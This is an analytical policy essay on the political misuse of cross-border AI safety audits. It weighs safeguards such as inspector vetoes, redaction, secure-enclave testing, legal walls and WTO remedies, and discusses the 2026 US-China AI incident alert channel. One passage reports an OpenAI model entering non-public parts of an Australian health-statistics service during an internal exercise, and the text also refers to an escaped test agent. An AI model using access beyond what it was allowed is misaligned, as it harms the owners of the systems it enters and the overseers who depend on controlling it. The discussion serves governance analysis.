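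The history of arms control is less encouraging for audits between rival countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms agreements during the Cold War, and that the first agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. The IAEA agreed on its model inspection rules thirteen years after its founding. Trager and colleagues concede that powerful countries shared an interest in safe aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, while their interests in AI diverge.

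Whether the benefits of audits outweigh the risk of misuse probably depends on the market. Between the United States and China, where bans are already spreading, even an audit that officials sometimes abused could leave developers better off, because they could get some models approved and would have a written result to challenge. Between the United States and Europe, developers can mostly sell their models without prior approval, so a compulsory certificate would give officials on both sides a new way to block a product during a tariff dispute.

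## Safeguards against political misuse and whether they would hold

Officials could misuse an AI safety audit by delaying it, biasing its standards, copying a developer's secrets, passing findings to other agencies or reopening an old approval. Most of the proposed safeguards come from older inspection regimes, several of which have been through serious political disputes.

### Choosing the inspectors

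The IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector it sends. Under its standard agreement, a state can object when the agency proposes an inspector or at any time afterwards, and the agency must then offer someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's board can take up the matter. A government can therefore exclude a suspected spy without rejecting inspection. A similar rule would help an AI developer worried that inspectors might steal its training methods.

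Iran has shown how a state can abuse the rule. In September 2023, days after the United States, Britain, France and Germany criticised it at a board meeting, Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they were about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. Iran had the legal right to do this. It closely resembled a retaliatory review, except that Iran was open about its motive: its foreign ministry blamed the four governments for politicising the board.

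Refusing auditors would do more damage in AI because so few people can do the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first assessment in which an outsider got employee-like access to a developer's internal systems. For that assessment, one person from METR, an American evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic. A government that could veto individual auditors could stall an audit indefinitely without refusing the audit itself.

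The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter version of the rule. A state has 30 days to reject names on the inspectors' list, silence counts as acceptance, and once the state has received notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from that team. An AI body could copy this by approving a pool of auditors before any developer applies. The pool would need many auditors from third countries, because when relations are bad, the United States and China would probably each reject all of the other's nationals.

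### Redaction and confidentiality

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information from an evaluator's public report. The evaluator would control the rest of the text and would state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. Developers could protect trade secrets by supervising evaluators on site, limiting what they take away and making them wait before working for a competitor.

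These terms would work well against a developer that wants to hide bad news but less well against a government, because a contract binds only the people who sign it. A court or agency in the evaluator's own country could still order the evaluator to hand over notes. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to cover legally compelled disclosure, but a contract can do little more than require the evaluator to warn the developer.

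They also want evaluators to take serious concerns to a government body if the developer's own oversight fails. That is sensible when everyone involved is in one country. But if a Chinese evaluator found a serious fault at an American developer, the two sides would need to have agreed beforehand which government to tell, and that government would then have material for a case against the developer.

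Secrecy can also protect a regulator, as SAMR's confidential conditions on Nvidia did. An audit agreement could allow redaction of how a model works, but not of the standard applied, the result or the reasons for the decision.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Some chips have a secure area that could test a model without revealing its weights to the auditor. The developer would encrypt the weights and the auditor would encrypt the questions. The secure area would decrypt both, run the test and release only an agreed result, such as a score, with a signature proving which program had run. The developer would not see the questions, so it could not train the next version on them.

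Even if the auditor also received the model's answers, a short test would reveal little that could be used to copy the model. Five runs of a 200-question test produce 1,000 answers, while the copying campaigns that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers involved more than 16 million exchanges. Tests of agents would reveal more because they can produce long records of work for each task.

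But the signature depends on a key that the chipmaker installs. China's internet regulator has accused Nvidia of possible backdoors, so it is unlikely to accept Nvidia's signature as proof, and Washington is unlikely to accept Huawei's. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed surveillance planes over one another, had to address a similar problem. The observed country could inspect the visiting plane before the flight or supply its own (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). For AI, the host could supply the computers and let visitors take apart a few chosen at random.

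That solution worked technically, but the United States left the treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the next year.

Some checks need much less trust. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. But cryptography can't stop an official from postponing a test or choosing a pass mark that suits domestic companies.

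### A legal wall around audit findings

A legal wall would forbid the body that receives an audit from passing the findings to competition, privacy or trade officials, and forbid those officials from using them. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots report their mistakes to the space agency NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use a report to punish a pilot unless it involves an accident or a crime.

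A wall would encourage a developer to disclose by lowering the chance that reporting leads to a fine. In the earlier example of the escaped test agent, reporting costs the company less than silence once that chance falls from 10% to below 5%, so the company has to believe that the wall will hold more than half the time. If it expects a hostile foreign government to fine it 40% of the time without a wall, it has to believe that the wall will hold more than seven times in eight.

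Rival governments would find it hard to trust each other to keep safety reports separate from enforcement. The American system works partly because the FAA wants pilots to keep reporting and partly because a pilot can go to court. A government in a trade dispute may care more about the dispute than about receiving future reports. China's National Intelligence Law also obliges organisations to support intelligence work, and American agencies have their own compulsory powers. Even if officials honour the separation, what they learn from a report can show them where to look, and they can then open a separate case and collect the same evidence lawfully.

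### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

Published criteria are probably the easiest safeguard to adopt. If the certifying body sets the questions, the number of attempts and the pass mark before it sees any model, an auditor can't test a Chinese model five times and an American one once. But publishing the criteria doesn't help if officials biased the standard when they wrote it, so countries would also have to draft it together.

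Deadlines help only if officials can't extend them. The review period in the Mellanox case began late and was then restarted, so a deadline for AI certificates would have to run from the day the developer applies and limit the total length of all pauses. If the certifying body missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, as companies can under Chinese merger law. An official could still meet the deadline by refusing the certificate. A better rule for updates to an approved product would keep the old certificate valid until the body decides, so that a delay would not hurt the developer.

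Appeals help most where companies dare to file them. TikTok appealed in Ireland, but foreign chipmakers seldom do so in China. An international arbitration panel could hear such cases instead, but it would have to rule within weeks to help a developer whose model will soon be out of date, and its rulings would work only if the losing government complied.

### Regulators who already rely on foreign colleagues

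The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the plan stalled because American officials did not finish judging whether European inspectors met their standards. A new version took effect in November 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA, the American medicines regulator, had recognised the inspectorate of every member state. Each side may still inspect a factory itself. The arrangement appears to have survived the transatlantic tariff disputes since 2018, probably because it saves both agencies work and lets them send inspectors to riskier plants elsewhere. It took about twenty years to build, even between friendly governments, and neither side has an equivalent with China.

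The Common Criteria cover security products such as firewalls and smart cards. Licensed laboratories test a product, a national body certifies it, and more than 30 member countries recognise the certificate. Since 2014 the members have mostly limited this recognition to shallower tests and jointly written requirements, and a member can refuse a certificate for products that protect classified information. China has adopted the criteria as a national standard but is not a member of the recognition arrangement. Huawei obtained certificates for some of its network equipment, but they did not stop the American restrictions, because Washington objected to the company's ties to Beijing, not to a measured flaw. A certified DeepSeek model would face the same objection.

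In aviation, the country where a plane is designed certifies it, and others usually accept that certificate after a lighter review. China made its own decisions about Boeing's 737 MAX. It grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the day after its second fatal crash and two days before the United States did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but China waited until December 2021.

Many observers blamed the trade dispute for China's delay in clearing the Boeing 737 MAX. The Chinese regulator had set three conditions: approved design changes, properly trained pilots, and clear findings about the crashes. In 2021 it said it still had major safety concerns, and it held its own test flight that August. Other regulators were similarly cautious. India cleared the plane in August 2021, and Indonesia, where the first crash happened, did so a few weeks after China. The FAA had missed the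 original fault, so foreign regulators had good reason to stop relying on its judgment. Chinese airlines, which owned nearly 100 of the planes, bore much of the cost.

The later delay looks more political. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the plane again until January 2023, and Boeing resumed deliveries to China a year after that. The collapse of air travel under China's pandemic rules explains some of the delay but perhaps not all. In September 2021 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, accused Beijing of stopping its airlines from buying Boeing planes.

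Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that China had told its airlines to stop accepting Boeing jets, and a month later, after a tariff truce, that it had lifted the order. Beijing left the planes' safety certificate alone because halting deliveries was an easier way to apply pressure and didn't require it to call a plane dangerous while its own citizens were flying in it. China may have no such alternative with AI models. Its authorities can't cancel orders for a chatbot that has no legal market there, so a safety review would be one of the few ways they could apply pressure.

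### Why trade law gives little protection

If a country denies a developer a certificate for political reasons, the developer can't sue at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its government has to bring the case. WTO rules on technical standards forbid discrimination against foreign goods and require countries to test them promptly. But a model that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, and a country's duties on services depend largely on what it promised when it joined the WTO.

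Both sets of rules also contain a security exception. A government may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in a war or other emergency in international relations. The first ruling on the exception came in April 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries.

The panel rejected Russia's argument that the WTO had no power to review its decision, and the similar view the United States took of the exception. It held that judges can decide whether an emergency exists. It also held that a government must state its security interest in good faith and that the measure must have at least a plausible connection with that interest. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more specific the government must be about its interest. Russia still won because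 its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were clearly an emergency.

This test would catch some pretexts. In December 2022, WTO panels used similar reasoning to rule against American steel tariffs, finding that the tensions Washington cited were not grave enough. But the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because Washington has blocked the appointment of new judges, so the rulings have no force. The EU and China have joined a substitute appeal system, so a dispute between them could end in a binding decision. The United States has not joined, so a dispute between it and China probably could not.

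A refusal on AI safety grounds would also pass the plausibility test easily, because a model that helps with cyberattacks is obviously connected to security. The dispute would be over whether US-China rivalry amounts to an emergency. Ukraine waited 31 months for a ruling on its complaint. A frontier model would be two generations old by then, and WTO remedies don't compensate companies for sales they have already lost.

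### The US–China channel as a live test

The US and China, the two governments with the most reason to distrust each other's regulators, began discussing an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026. In talks in Manhattan, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each side tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented the system as a line of communication, not a treaty. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set it up, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

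The published texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are very short and don't quite match. The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, although Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) described the September talks as the countries' first on AI. The Geneva talks led to no standing arrangement, but in November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

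Nobody has said publicly who will run the U.S.-China alert channel. The governments also haven't said which incidents count or what the recipient of an alert should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. It also mentions an OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's network and had no obvious way to tell whether it was an accident or an attack.

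An American alert would settle that question quickly, but it would also be an admission that an American company's model had broken into a Chinese system. Nothing the two governments have published would stop the Chinese authorities from using that admission to open a cybersecurity review. Washington could likewise answer a Chinese alert with sanctions. Governments using the channel therefore face the same disclosure problem that companies face with regulators.

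The choice of negotiators adds to the risk. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, who were also bargaining over tariffs and rare earths. Officials senior enough to reach an agreement can also trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. China has suspended safety talks over unrelated disputes before. It cancelled military talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and it halted arms-control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

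Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that "safety" is a pretext for containment. Greer said that export controls on AI chips were not up for discussion, although Beijing has pressed to discuss them. Two weeks before the summit, American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its chip restrictions again just before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beijing could see an American request to compare notes on testing as an attempt to learn how good Chinese models are and then decide what to restrict next.

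The suspicion is easier to document among commentators than among officials. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected tighter controls to follow. Chinese officials have sounded warmer. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) cites the Chinese account of the September summit, in which Xi offered to continue the dialogue and work jointly against misuse of AI. American officials have been fairly candid. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying "our interests will not always coincide".

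In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails", which they did not define. The trade truce expires in January 2027. If it lapses and the channel keeps working, that will be the first good evidence that the two governments can separate AI safety from trade.

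### What would survive a retaliating regulator

| Form of cooperation | What a government could do in a dispute | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Stop attending | Both sides keep what they have learned |
| Incident alerts | Ignore them, or open a case on the strength of one | Governments report only what the other would discover anyway |
| Mutual recognition between allies | Suspend it or inspect again | It lasts, because both regulators would have more work without it |
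| Foreign audits of individual companies | Delay, refuse auditors, reopen approvals | Developers withdraw from the market |
| Certifying countries | Vote to withdraw a certificate | Deadlock, or a ban on a whole country's AI |

Sharing test methods carries the least risk of political misuse because no company is under review. American and Chinese researchers could agree on how many attempts a dangerous-capability test needs or how to report its results, and each side would then test its own country's models. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and research into verification are among the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear explosions to compare their methods. This helped the two governments agree on how to check compliance with a limit on nuclear testing.

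Sharing a good test of whether a model could help make biological weapons means sharing dangerous knowledge, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that one side could hide a backdoor in jointly built software. The bigger weakness is that even with shared methods, Washington wouldn't know whether a particular Chinese model had passed. Each side would have to take the other's word, which even regulators from friendly countries stopped doing after the 737 MAX crashes.

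Certifying countries instead of companies would remove many of the small abuses, because foreign officials would no longer handle individual products. But a single political decision would then affect every developer in the country. Country ratings in aviation can have a similarly broad effect. After the FAA downgraded its rating of Mexico's aviation regulator in May 2021, no Mexican airline could add flights to the United States until September 2023, regardless of its own safety record.

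The body's voting rules would then matter more than its tests. The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering, works by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but has repeatedly declined Ukraine's requests to blacklist it. Consensus protects a country from a politically motivated majority but also lets friendly governments shield a country that deserves to fail. If Washington and Beijing both had a veto, neither would ever lose its certificate. Without vetoes, they would probably stay out or join on special terms, as they did with nuclear inspections, where the IAEA may inspect only the civilian sites they have volunteered.
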